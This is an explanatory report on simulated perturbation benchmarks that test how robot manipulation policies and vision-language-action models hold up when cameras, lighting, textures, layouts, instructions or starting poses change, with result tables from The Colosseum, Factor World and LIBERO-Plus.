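# Perturbation benchmarks in simulation for robot manipulation robustness

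## What a perturbation benchmark is and how robot policies are tested in simulation

A perturbation benchmark is a set of simulated tests for programs that control robot arms. Each test starts with a task the program can already do, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The tester changes one thing about the scene, such as the colour of the table or the position of a camera. The program then attempts the task many times, and the tester counts how many attempts still succeed. Researchers do this in simulation mainly because a simulator lets them change one thing and keep everything else the same. That is hard in a real room, where someone has to put the bowl back after every attempt and the daylight changes.

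Roboticists call the program that controls a robot a policy, and one attempt at a task an episode. The clean condition is the unperturbed test, with scenes like those in training. A perturbation factor is the property that the tester changes, and severity is how far it moves from its clean value. Two common measures of the damage are the absolute drop, which is clean success minus perturbed success, and relative robustness, which is perturbed success divided by clean success. A policy that succeeds in 90% of clean episodes and 45% of perturbed ones has an absolute drop of 45 percentage points and a relative robustness of 0.5. A weaker policy that goes from 40% to 20% has the same relative robustness but a drop of only 20 points, so the figure a benchmark reports affects how the two policies compare.

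### What a policy takes in and puts out

A manipulation policy runs in a loop. At each step it receives images from one or more cameras, an instruction in English and usually proprioception, meaning the robot's readings of its own joint angles and gripper position. It returns a command for the arm. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes a setup in which each command specifies the gripper's pose, with three numbers for position and three for orientation, and whether the gripper should be open or closed. The simulator then moves the arm, computes what happens to the objects and renders new images for the next step.

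Policies differ in how much movement each command covers. Some output a small movement at every step. Others output only the next keypoint, a pose at which the arm nearly stops or the gripper opens or closes, and a motion planner computes the path to it. Action chunking is a compromise in which the policy outputs a short sequence of upcoming movements at once.

They also differ in their cameras, which matters a lot. A third-person camera stands in front of the robot or beside it and captures the whole table. A wrist camera sits on the arm near the gripper, so it moves with the hand and gives a close view of whatever the robot is about to grasp. If a tester moves the third-person camera, the wrist view doesn't change, so a policy that uses both cameras still has one familiar view.

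### How policies learn

In behaviour cloning, a policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. Each demonstration is a list of observations paired with the actions the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the policy to minimize the average of L(π(o_t), a_t) over all recorded moments. Here o_t is the observation at time t (or the history of observations up to then), π(o_t) is the policy's output, a_t is the demonstrator's action, and L is a penalty that grows as the output moves away from that action.

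The demonstrations can come from people or from software. In *LIBERO*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had people steer a simulated arm with a 3D mouse and recorded 50 demonstrations per task. In *RLBench*, James, Ma and colleagues (2019) used a motion planner that follows waypoints the task's designer has placed in the scene, so it can produce any number of demonstrations.

This objective does not separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. If the table was brown in every demonstration, training does not penalize a policy for relying on that color. Errors also accumulate, because a slightly wrong movement takes the arm to a place that no demonstration covers, where the next movement is likely to be worse. For this reason, Pumacay and colleagues sort their tasks into difficulty tiers by length.

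A vision-language-action model, or VLA, begins as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet. Its developers then train it on robot demonstrations, often from many kinds of robot, until it outputs actions. Both stages count as pretraining. Fine-tuning comes next and again trains the model to copy demonstrations, but from a much smaller set that covers the tasks in the test. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA, an open VLA, was pretrained on more than 900,000 demonstrations. A group of ten LIBERO tasks has 500 demonstrations for fine-tuning.

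Researchers hope that pretraining will keep a policy working when the tablecloth changes or an instruction is reworded. Morgan and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. The vision and language parts are trained on very broad data, but the robot data used to learn movements are narrow by comparison. A model may therefore recognize an unfamiliar object and still fail to pick it up.

### How a simulator scores an episode

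The simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so scoring needs no human judge. Task designers write the goal as a condition on the state of the simulation. For the LIBERO task "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the condition has two parts, Open(top drawer) and In(bowl, top drawer), and the simulation stops as soon as both are true. RLBench tasks use short scripts to check for success. The script for taking the lid off a saucepan registers success only if a virtual sensor detects the lid and the gripper is holding it.

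Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write the quantity that all these tests estimate as

J = P[ G(s_t, l) = 1 for some t between 0 and H ]

where s_t is the state at time t, l is the instruction, G is the goal condition (1 if the state satisfies it, otherwise 0) and H is the time limit. In LIBERO's original experiments the limit was 600 steps. Testers estimate J by running a number of episodes from different starting positions and taking the share that succeed.

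Scoring is all or nothing. A gripper that misses the rim of the bowl by a few millimetres scores zero, as does an arm that never moves. In LIBERO, how the arm completes the task does not affect the score either, so accidentally knocking the bowl into the open drawer counts the same as placing it there. A success rate therefore does not show why a policy failed, and researchers who want to know have to watch the episodes or design further tests.

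### RLBench, ManiSkill and LIBERO

Most of the perturbation suites add their changes to one of three existing test beds.

RLBench is the oldest of these benchmarks, with 100 tasks that James and colleagues designed by hand, from reaching for a target to opening an oven and putting a tray in it. All the tasks share one scene, which has a Franka Panda arm (a common seven-joint research robot) on a wooden table, three lights, a stereo camera over the robot's shoulder and a camera on its wrist. Each task has variations, which usually differ in the target object or its colour, and each variation can have any number of episodes, which usually differ in the objects' positions. The Colosseum adds 14 perturbation factors to 20 of the 100 tasks, chosen because the scripted demonstrator could still complete them after the changes.

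RLBench's main drawback is that it is slow. Its simulator runs on CPUs, handles one scene at a time, and is slower than real time. Pumacay and colleagues ran 25 episodes for each of 235 test sets, or 5,875 episodes per policy, but 25 episodes give only a rough estimate of the success rate on each test set.

ManiSkill removes most of that limit. Its third version, described by Tao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) in *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI*, computes both the physics and the images for many scenes in parallel on a graphics processor and reaches more than 30,000 frames per second on some tasks. It covers twelve categories of task and more than 20 robots. In PickCube, a typical small task, a Panda arm has to grasp a cube at a random position and hold it still at a random target point. Each parallel scene can have its own objects,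 textures and camera pose, which suits perturbation testing because a tester can render over a thousand viewpoints in one batch.

Morgan and colleagues moved to ManiSkill for this reason in Colosseum V2, their successor to The Colosseum. It has 28 tasks, some for one arm and some for two, and 19 perturbation factors, with 200 episodes for each pairing of task and factor. That would make 106,400 episodes if every factor applied to every task. Morgan and colleagues report that a full evaluation takes less than half a day.

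LIBERO is the test bed on which VLA developers most often report results. Liu and colleagues built it on robosuite, an existing manipulation simulator, and supplied 130 tasks. Ninety of these are short tasks that served for pretraining experiments. The other 40 form what people now mean by "standard LIBERO", in four suites of ten:

- **Spatial:** the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and only their location shows which one the instruction means.
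- **Object:** the robot picks up and places a different object in each task.
- **Goal:** the objects and their layout stay the same across all ten tasks and only the goal differs, so the instruction is the only clue to what the robot should do.
- **Long:** the tasks take longer and combine several actions.

### What counts as a perturbation

Pumacay and colleagues give a formal definition. Let x be the policy's input and y the correct action. A perturbation changes the distribution of inputs,

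p(x_test) ≠ p(x_train)

and leaves the relation between input and correct action as it was:

p(y_test | x_test) = p(y_train | x_train)

Statisticians use the term covariate shift for a change in the inputs that doesn't change the correct response to them. A new tablecloth is an example. It changes many pixels, but the bowl is in the same place and the same movement is still correct. A policy that can put a bowl on a plate should also manage it on a checked cloth, so a failure counts against the policy.

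A new goal does not fit the formula. If the robot must now put the bowl on the stove instead of the plate in an unchanged scene, the image is the same but the correct movement is different. The formula would fit if the instruction were treated as part of x, but the test would then be whether the policy can do a task it has never been shown. Failing at that is more forgivable than failing at a familiar task because the tablecloth changed.

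Some benchmarks contain both kinds of change. Zhou and colleagues describe a task as an instruction l, an environment e and a goal condition G, where the environment consists of the visual background, the objects and their starting positions. Most of their perturbations replace something in l or e and keep G fixed. Their "task" perturbation replaces G, so its scores should be reported separately from the rest.

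Even some of the standard factors are awkward cases. The Colosseum includes changes to friction and mass. A heavy block can look exactly like a light one but need a different push, so the same input can require different actions. Strictly speaking, this breaks the second equation. Moving a camera causes a similar problem for a policy that has no information about where its camera is, because the same picture can correspond to different positions of the bowl relative to the arm. These tests are still worth running, but it is less obvious that a perfect policy would score 100% on them.

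The suites also define the clean condition differently. The Colosseum varies object positions in every test episode without counting this as a perturbation. Colosseum V2 treats randomized starting poses as a perturbation factor, and displacement of the target object is one of the main perturbations in the LIBERO-based suites. A clean score from The Colosseum therefore includes some variation that a clean score from LIBERO mostly lacks.

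### Why a high score on standard LIBERO is weak evidence of generalization

Standard LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on. According to Zhou and colleagues, the instruction, background, objects and goal condition are the same in training and testing, and only the starting positions differ, by amounts they call "visually imperceptible".

Liu and colleagues print an example scene file that shows how much object positions can vary. The simulator draws the positions of the bowl and the plate from separate squares, each 0.05 units wide, and the cabinet's position from a square 0.02 units wide. All three objects keep a fixed rotation. The file doesn't specify the unit, but it is probably metres, which would make the bowl's square five centimetres wide.

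With 50 demonstrations spread over such a patch, nearly every test position is close to one that the policy has already copied. The policy can succeed by blending neighbouring demonstrations (interpolation), without having learned to find a bowl. A policy that does locate bowls would also score 95% or more, so the standard test can't distinguish between the two. Suspicion that policies were interpolating grew when Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that modest changes to the camera or the robot's starting pose reduced models' success rates from 95% to below 30%.

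LIBERO was built to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and learning a new task may erase an earlier one. For that purpose, it does no harm if the test scenes resemble the training scenes. The resemblance became a problem when the field adopted the same 40 tasks as a general measure of how good a VLA is.

Scores on the test are also now close to the maximum. In 2023, the best network that Liu and colleagues trained on a whole suite at once scored 0.83 out of 1 on Spatial and 0.48 on Long. In September 2026, *MachEmbodied-U0* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report from the carmaker Li Auto, listed an average of 99.0% for the company's own model and between 96.6% and 99.3% for ten others. All of these are developers' own figures, and the Li Auto team copied the other ten from published reports without rerunning the models. The evaluation uses 50 starting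 positions for each of 40 tasks, or 2,000 episodes, so the gap between 99.0% and 99.3% is about six episodes.

Wen and colleagues describe standard LIBERO as "nearly saturated", but simulated manipulation as a whole is far from saturated. The same pretrained model, fine-tuned separately, averaged 11.18% success on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks that also tests precision and memory.

### The policies that recur

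Seven policies come up again and again in the experiments.

| Policy | What it is | Wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| PerAct | A small network (about 33 million parameters), trained from scratch, that rebuilds the scene as a 3D grid of coloured cells and picks the cell to move to next | Very probably, in The Colosseum |
| RVT | A network of similar size, also trained from scratch, that rebuilds the scene in 3D and renders it again from fixed virtual viewpoints before choosing the next keypoint | Very probably, in The Colosseum |
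| ACT | Action Chunking Transformer, trained from scratch, which outputs a run of movements at once | Depends on the setup |
| OpenVLA | An open VLA with pretraining on more than 900,000 robot demonstrations | No |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA with a revised fine-tuning method and an extra camera | Yes |
| π0 | A VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that generates continuous movements by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action step by step | Usually |
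| π0.5 | The successor to π0, with added training data from more robots and from the web | Usually |

PerAct and RVT receive four camera views with depth. To perturb the camera, Pumacay and colleagues move the front camera and the two shoulder cameras but not the fourth, which is almost certainly RLBench's wrist camera. Both policies use the depth readings to rebuild the scene in three dimensions, which makes them less dependent on the position of any one camera.

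The clearest comparison for the VLAs comes from Fei and colleagues, who tested OpenVLA-OFT with its wrist camera and in a version labeled OpenVLA-OFT_w that uses only the third-person view. On standard LIBERO, without perturbations, the model scores 97.1% with the wrist camera and 95.3% without it. Plain OpenVLA, which also lacks a wrist camera, scores 76.5%, so most of OpenVLA-OFT's gain over it must come from something other than the extra view.

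## Single-factor tests of policies trained for one set of tasks: Factor World and The Colosseum

Early perturbation benchmarks for manipulation tested small policies trained only on the tasks being tested. *KitchenShift* (Xing, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) trained policies in a simulated kitchen and then changed factors such as the lighting, the camera view or an object's orientation. It covered seven factors and three tasks, and the imitation-learning methods it tested were not robust even to minor changes.

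### Factor World

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a larger suite called Factor World, with 19 tasks and 11 factors, in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. They added the factors to Meta-World, an existing set of simulated tabletop tasks in which the table, its position and the background never change.

The experiments in the Factor World paper use three of the benchmark's tasks (moving a block to a goal, moving a block between two bins, and opening a door) and seven of its factors: lighting, distractor objects, background, table texture, object texture, table position and camera position. They leave out object size and shape because it is hard to script a demonstrator that can handle any object, and the arm's starting pose because a robot's operator can usually control it. Object positions change in every episode, so they don't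 count as a perturbation here.

In Factor World, Xie and colleagues trained each policy in 5, 20, 50 or 100 environments, where an environment is one random draw for every factor, such as a particular table texture together with a particular camera position. The total number of demonstrations was the same regardless of the number of environments. To test a factor, they kept the training environments as they were except for that factor, which they gave 100 new values. The textures came from a pool of 162 images, half used only for training and half only for testing.

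Their measure is the generalization gap,

gap(F) = P_T − P_F

where P_T is the success rate in the training environments and P_F is the success rate after factor F changes. A policy that succeeds in 80% of episodes in its training environments and 50% with new table textures has a gap of 0.3 for table texture. This is the absolute drop again, but measured from a varied starting point.

In simulation, new lighting and new distractors were the easiest changes, followed by new backgrounds. New table textures, table positions, object textures and camera positions were all harder, even though the camera moved by at most 2.5 centimetres along each axis in the main experiment. The training and test cameras came from the same range, so the policy only had to interpolate between views it had already seen. The gap roughly doubled as Xie and colleagues widened the range in steps to 7.5 centimetres.

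More varied training helped with every factor. With 5 training environments the largest gap was 0.4, and with 100 environments all the gaps were below 0.1. Some policies became slightly worse in the training environments. Xie and colleagues suspect the network was too small to fit so many different scenes.

Xie and colleagues tested two pretrained image encoders, CLIP (trained on images and captions) and R3M (trained on videos of people using their hands). Policies built on them did well in the training environments but much worse in new ones. CLIP did better than a network trained from scratch when objects had new textures, but about the same on most other factors.

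Xie and colleagues also tested all 21 pairs of factors. For 16 pairs, the success rate was within 6% of the rate for the harder factor alone. They took this as support for studying factors one at a time.

The distractor result needs some caution. The 170 distractors came from a set of scanned household objects that *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023) excludes from its experiments because the textures have flawed colouring. The distractors may therefore have looked less like real clutter than intended, though it's hard to know whether this made them easier or harder to ignore.

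### How The Colosseum changes a task

The Colosseum followed a year later. Its basic design is stricter than Factor World's because the policies train only on demonstrations without perturbations. Their scores on perturbed tasks therefore measure zero-shot robustness.

Pumacay and colleagues divide the objects in each task into two kinds. The robot handles the target object, such as a wine bottle, and acts indirectly on the receiving object, such as the rack the bottle goes into. Twelve of the 14 factors change the appearance, size or surroundings of these objects, or the robot's view of them.

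| Factor | How it changes | Tasks it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Target colour | One of 20 colours | 20 |
| Target texture | One of 213 textures | 10 |
| Target size | A scaling factor from a range set for each task | 17 |
| Receiver colour | One of 20 colours | 13 |
| Receiver texture | One of 213 textures | 7 |
| Receiver size | A scaling factor from a range set for each task | 8 |
| Table colour | One of 20 colours | 20 |
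| Table texture | One of 213 textures | 20 |
| Background texture | One of 213 textures on the walls | 20 |
| Lighting | Red, green and blue values between 0 and 0.5, on all three lights | 20 |
| Distractors | Extra objects from a set of 78 | 20 |
| Camera pose | Up to 0.1 in position along each axis and 0.05 in each angle | 20 |

The other two factors, friction and mass, apply to only a few tasks.

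The size ranges differ between tasks. A basketball can shrink or grow by 25%, but a hockey stick by only 5%, because a larger change would interfere with the task. When an object changes size, the scripted demonstrator's waypoints scale or move in proportion, so the demonstrator can still do the task.

Pumacay and colleagues do not specify the units for the camera changes. They are probably metres and radians, in which case the camera moves by up to 10 centimetres along each axis and turns by up to about 3 degrees around each. That change is small enough that a person could easily find the same bottle in the images from before and after.

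Each policy trains on 100 clean demonstrations per task, or 2,000 in all. The training data include RLBench's own variations, such as opening the top, middle or bottom drawer. Testing uses only one variation per task, such as the bottom drawer, so that a change in success is easier to attribute to the perturbation. Each policy attempts every applicable pairing of task and factor 25 times.

Four policies went through this procedure. PerAct and RVT use depth images to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions. R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP use ordinary colour images. Each has a frozen image encoder, R3M or MVP, and a small trainable network that turns the encoder's output into the gripper's next pose. MVP was trained to fill in hidden parts of 4.5 million images. A fifth system, VoxPoser, is not trained on demonstrations and uses a language model to write code that plans the motion.

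### Which factors did the most damage

Pumacay and colleagues report that success rates fell by 30 to 50%, in relative terms, across the perturbation factors. They name distractors, the colour of the target object and lighting as the most damaging. Applying every factor at once lowered success rates by at least 75%.

The per-task results are more uneven. The percentages below are the two 3D policies' success rates, averaged over the 20 tasks.

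| Condition | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.5 | 43.6 |
| Target colour | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Distractors | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Lighting | 29.1 | 34.0 |
| Table colour | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| Table texture | 23.2 | 45.2 |
| Background texture | 33.5 | 46.4 |
| Camera pose | 36.3 | 42.2 |

Changes in target colour, distractors and lighting all hurt both PerAct and RVT, though lighting ranks only fourth in harm for each. Distractors cut RVT's successes by more than half and PerAct's by about a fifth. New table textures hurt PerAct more than any of these changes but make no difference to RVT.

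Most of these losses are smaller than 30%, probably partly because of the method of averaging. PerAct slides a block to its target in 24% of clean episodes and 4% of episodes with a recoloured block. That is a relative loss of 83%, but it lowers the average success rate over 20 tasks by only one point. Averaging the percentage changes gives much more weight to tasks that a policy rarely completes.

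Colour changes still affect the 3D policies because their inputs include colour. PerAct's grid records whether each cell is occupied and what colour it is, and RVT's rendered images are also in colour. Neither policy was pretrained on real images, so both learned what a wine bottle looks like from 100 demonstrations, which gave no evidence that its colour was irrelevant. Pumacay and colleagues give the same explanation for the effect of distractors, which never appeared in the training scenes.

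In Factor World, by contrast, distractors were among the easiest changes. Its policies, unlike The Colosseum's, had trained with other distractors. How hard a factor is therefore depends partly on what varied during training, so a ranking of factors from one benchmark may not hold in another.

VoxPoser succeeds at only two of the 20 tasks, though it looks very robust to the perturbations. It slides the block to its target in 76% of clean episodes and in 60 to 88% of perturbed episodes, depending on the perturbation. Pumacay and colleagues labelled the objects in the simulator by hand with the names used in the instructions, which may have made recoloured objects easier for VoxPoser to recognize.

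### Why PerAct and RVT tolerate a moved camera

The two benchmarks also give different results for camera changes. A new camera position was one of the hardest changes in Factor World, but in The Colosseum it lowered RVT's score by 1.4 points and slightly raised PerAct's. The results differ because the policies process images differently before choosing an action.

A depth camera records a distance d for every pixel (u, v). If the camera's pose is known, a program can work out where the point in that pixel is in the room:

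X = R · d · K⁻¹ · (u, v, 1)ᵀ + t

Here K describes the camera's lens and image size. R and t are the camera's orientation and position, and X is the point's position, all relative to the robot. When the camera moves, the bowl appears at different pixels and a different distance, and R and t change too. These changes cancel out, so X stays the same for any given point on the bowl.

PerAct applies this calculation to the images from all four cameras and merges the points into one grid. *Perceiver-Actor* (2022), which introduced PerAct, describes a grid that covers one cubic metre with 100 cells along each side, so each cell is a centimetre wide. The policy then picks the cell where the centre of the gripper's fingers should go next. Because both the input and the output are positions relative to the robot, the policy does not have to account for where the cameras are.

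*RVT* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the original camera images with new ones. It collects the points into a cloud and renders that cloud from virtual cameras fixed relative to the robot's base. *3D-MVP* (2024), which builds on RVT, lists five of these cameras, at the top, left, right, front and back of the workspace. RVT marks promising locations for the gripper in each rendered image, projects these marks back into 3D space and chooses the point with the highest combined score. Moving a real camera hardly changes the rendered images, because the virtual cameras stay in place.

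They can still change a little, because a moved camera may capture a surface that was hidden before or miss one that was visible. Training probably helps RVT handle such differences, because Goyal and colleagues shift the whole point cloud by up to 12.5 centimetres along each axis and rotate it by up to 45 degrees during training.

The R3M and MVP policies are 2D and have no such step. They receive colour images without depth or any information about where the cameras are, so they have to learn a direct link between where an object appears in the image and where the gripper should go. That link is only correct for the camera views used in training. If a camera a metre from the bowl turns by 3 degrees, the bowl appears where an object about 5 centimetres to its side would have appeared before, and a gripper that goes there will miss.

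The mechanism is convincing, but The Colosseum's own results for 2D policies are poor evidence for it. Without any perturbation, the R3M policy averages 2.9% success and the MVP policy 3.4%, so there is little room for a decline. Camera changes reduce these figures to 0.8% and 2.6%. Most of the loss comes from one task, closing a box, where R3M falls from 32% to 8% and MVP from 40% to 12%. On two other tasks, closing a laptop and turning on an oven, MVP does better with the moved cameras.

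The 2D policies' low scores in The Colosseum were predictable. Goyal and colleagues list two earlier image-only policies that averaged 1.3% on 18 RLBench tasks, where PerAct reached 49.4% and RVT 62.9%. The 2D and 3D policies in The Colosseum also differ in several ways, since the 3D policies have depth images and train more than 30 million parameters, while the 2D policies train about 3 million on top of a frozen encoder. Factor World is better evidence that camera changes are a problem for 2D policies, because its policies could do the tasks before the changes.

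The tolerance of the 3D policies also depends on R and t being correct. If PerAct kept using the old pose after a camera had moved by 10 centimetres, the points from that camera would be about 10 centimetres out of place. Since success hardly changes, the simulator almost certainly gives the policies the new pose. In their real-robot tests, Pumacay and colleagues recalibrated the camera after moving it. The result therefore applies to a camera that someone has deliberately moved and recalibrated. PerAct and RVT could be quite vulnerable if a camera gets knocked without anyone noticing.

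One task is an exception even with correct calibration. RVT moves a clothes hanger from one holder to another in 80% of unperturbed episodes, but in none after the cameras are moved. Its success rate on this task also falls to zero when the lighting, the table colour or the hanger's colour changes, but rises to 100% with a new table texture.

### Limits of The Colosseum's results

Swings like that are hard to interpret because Pumacay and colleagues trained each policy once and evaluated it with one random seed, whereas Xie and colleagues used five seeds for each task. If RVT were trained again, it might handle the hanger quite differently, and the gap between PerAct and RVT on table textures could also be partly due to chance.

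Some of the clean scores look unreliable too. PerAct opens a drawer in 28% of clean episodes, but in 80% with a new table colour and 76% with moved cameras. Chance is unlikely to produce such a large difference, even with only 25 episodes per condition, and it's hard to see why a new table colour would help. A few clean scores, such as 65% for closing a box, cannot come from 25 episodes, which can only give multiples of 4%. If a clean score is too low, every loss measured against it will be too small.

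The factors also cover different tasks, so their raw averages are not comparable. For example, new receiver textures apply to only seven tasks. PerAct averages 17.7% with these textures, which looks worse than any condition in the table of results above, but it averages only 21.1% on the same seven tasks without any perturbation. Pumacay and colleagues correct for this by calculating percentage changes from the clean scores on the same tasks. No correction is possible where the clean score is zero, as it is for PerAct on six of the 20 tasks and for RVT on four.

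Perhaps the biggest limit of The Colosseum's results today is that all four trained policies predict keypoints. In the RLBench tasks used to develop PerAct, a demonstration has between 2 and 17 keypoints, so the policy makes few decisions. The results can't be carried over to VLAs, which usually command the arm much more often, giving small errors more chances to build up.

Researchers still use the benchmark for 3D policies. *Hyperbolic Multiview Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests a new pretraining method on 12 of the benchmark's single-factor conditions, with the same 100 clean demonstrations per task, and finds substantial gains under every change of texture. In Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues replaced the keypoint policies with ACT and π0.5 and made the wording of the instruction a separate perturbation factor.

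## Single-factor tests of vision-language-action models: LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten VLAs, changing one factor at a time in the 40 standard LIBERO tasks. The models had learned the tasks from clean demonstrations, so the scores measure zero-shot robustness. *DIVA* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, describes this zero-shot evaluation as the official protocol.

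Fei and colleagues first released the paper on 15 October 2025 and revised it that December. In June 2026 they published a version at CVPR, a computer vision conference, with a new subtitle but the same seven factors and main finding. The scores below come from the December revision.

### What the benchmark changes

| Factor | What changes | Range | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position and orientation of the third-person camera | 1.01 to 2.00 times the original distance; positions within cones of 15° to 75° around the scene; turns of 2° to 10° | 1,599 |
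| Robot start | The arm's joint angles at the start of the episode | Offsets of 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,550 |
| Language | A language model rewrites the instruction | Three styles of rewriting | 1,537 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | Separate settings for each | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface | 950 scene textures | 1,076 |
| Image noise | Motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass | Five levels of each | 1,601 |
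| Layout | Extra objects, or a new position and rotation for the target object | 416 possible extra objects | 1,525 |

Fei and colleagues count 21 kinds of change across the seven factors but describe only 20 in their appendix. The missing one may be the camera's field of view, which they mention in the main text.

Some of the perturbation ranges in LIBERO-Plus are large. A camera one metre from the centre of the scene shifts by 26 centimetres when it is moved 15 degrees around that centre, and by about 1.2 metres when it is moved 75 degrees. The Colosseum's cameras moved by at most 10 centimetres along each axis. Fei and colleagues call their perturbations "modest", which is a fair description of the smallest camera movements but not the largest.

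The joint-angle offsets have no stated unit but are almost certainly in radians. A caption suggests that each number is the combined size of the change over all the joints. If the gripper is half a metre from the base of the arm, an offset of 0.1 radians at the base moves the gripper by 5 centimetres, and an offset of 0.5 moves it by about 25 centimetres.

The rewritten instructions vary a lot in difficulty. For the task of pushing a plate to the front of the stove, one rewrite just adds a remark about turning on the burner, while another replaces "plate" with "the flat surface used for holding food".

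Fei and colleagues generated 500 variants for each combination of LIBERO suite and factor, 14,000 in total. They removed the variants that all or most of the models could do and rebalanced the rest, which left 10,030 tasks. A model attempts each of these once, compared with 50 times for each standard LIBERO task. One attempt is reasonable because each of the 40 original tasks has about 250 variants.

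The paper therefore contains two sets of scores, one for the 14,000 candidates and one for the final 10,030 tasks. Every model scores lower on the final set under changes to the camera, the robot's starting state, language and layout, as expected after easy variants were removed. OpenVLA-OFT falls from 59.7% to 56.4% for camera changes and from 37.2% to 31.9% for starting-state changes. However, all ten models score higher on the final set under lighting and background changes. NORA's lighting score, for example, rises from 31.0% to 45.7%. Removing easy variants can't explain these increases, so the likely reason is the rebalancing, which altered the mix of changes within each factor.

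### Results for ten models

The table below gives success rates, in percent, on the 14,000 candidates, with factors ordered from the largest average drop in success to the smallest. Fei and colleagues report these results next to the clean scores, and the candidates were not selected by difficulty.

| Model | Clean | Camera | Robot start | Noise | Layout | Lighting | Language | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
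| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 90.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
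| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 17.6 | 63.9 | 31.0 | 67.0 | 50.5 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 12.2 | 39.4 | 29.4 | 44.2 | 14.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 |

Six of these models have not appeared earlier in this report. OpenVLA-OFT_m is one OpenVLA-OFT model fine-tuned on all four LIBERO suites. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT further trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the tasks and learns from its successes. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs movement sequences as compressed codes. NORA is a smaller VLA with three billion parameters, WorldVLA also learns to predict the next camera image, and UniVLA learns part of its action vocabulary from video.

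Averaged over the ten models, the absolute drop is 62 points for changes to the camera, 60 for the robot's starting state, 40 for image noise, about 30 each for layout and lighting, 25 for language and 23 for background. Four of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, so these averages give that design extra weight.

OpenVLA-OFT loses only 4.7 points when the background changes, but 37.4 when the camera moves and 59.9 when the arm starts in a different position. π0 loses 78.4 points when the camera moves and 87.6 when the arm's starting position changes. The paper's abstract reports a fall from about 95% to below 30%, which fits three of the models, π0, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT_w. In this table, OpenVLA-OFT stays above 37% on every factor.

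Scores on standard LIBERO poorly predict performance under perturbation. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT_w differ by 0.1 points on standard LIBERO and by 38 points when the layout changes.

Success rates also differ widely between suites, which the averages don't show. On the final 10,030 tasks, when the lighting is changed, π0-FAST succeeds in 95.3% of Goal tasks but only 37.0% of Spatial tasks, and UniVLA succeeds in 96.6% of Spatial tasks but only 25.6% of Object tasks. It's hard to attribute these differences to the lighting changes themselves, because UniVLA does very well on Spatial, where π0-FAST does worst.

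When instructions are rewritten, models usually succeed least often in the Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies the task. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 99.0% of Object tasks but 53.2% of Goal tasks, and Goal is also the lowest-scoring suite for six other models. The small average drop in success with rewritten instructions is therefore weak evidence that the models understand paraphrases. Fei and colleagues concluded from further tests with blank instructions that models often ignore the wording altogether.

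The π0 figures need more caution than the rest. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026), using numbers from another paper, lists π0 at 61.0% on LIBERO-Plus when the camera changes and 40.8% when the robot's starting state changes. Fei and colleagues' final set gives 13.8% and 6.0%. Both versions of π0 score above 90% on clean tasks, so the fine-tuning or the evaluation set-up probably differed in some way that doesn't show up in standard LIBERO scores. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, which tested 17 perturbations separately from LIBERO-Plus, found π0 especially robust. The 6.6% score is therefore best read as a result for one set of π0 weights.

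### Why the camera and the starting pose matter most

Most VLAs, like the policies in Factor World, receive colour images without depth or camera poses. They learn which movement reaches a bowl at a given position in the image. When the camera moves, that position corresponds to a different place in the scene, so the learned movement takes the gripper to the wrong place. New lighting or a new table texture doesn't change the bowl's position in the image, so the learned movement still works.

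A new starting pose causes a different mismatch. Models fine-tuned on LIBERO generally command small movements relative to the gripper's current pose. Suppose the gripper starts 30 centimetres to the left of the bowl in every demonstration. A model can succeed on the clean task by learning to move 30 centimetres to the right. If the gripper starts 10 centimetres further left, the same movements stop 10 centimetres short. *Afford-VLA* (2026) points out that the scene and the instruction haven't changed, so the model must adapt its path rather than repeat a fixed motion. A model that had learned to move the gripper to the bowl from any starting position would still succeed, but demonstrations that always begin in nearly the same pose don't force it to learn that.

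Fei and colleagues show failed episodes that fit this account. The arm reaches for the wrong place when the camera has been moved. If the robot starts in a different state, its path drifts and the gripper ends up off target.

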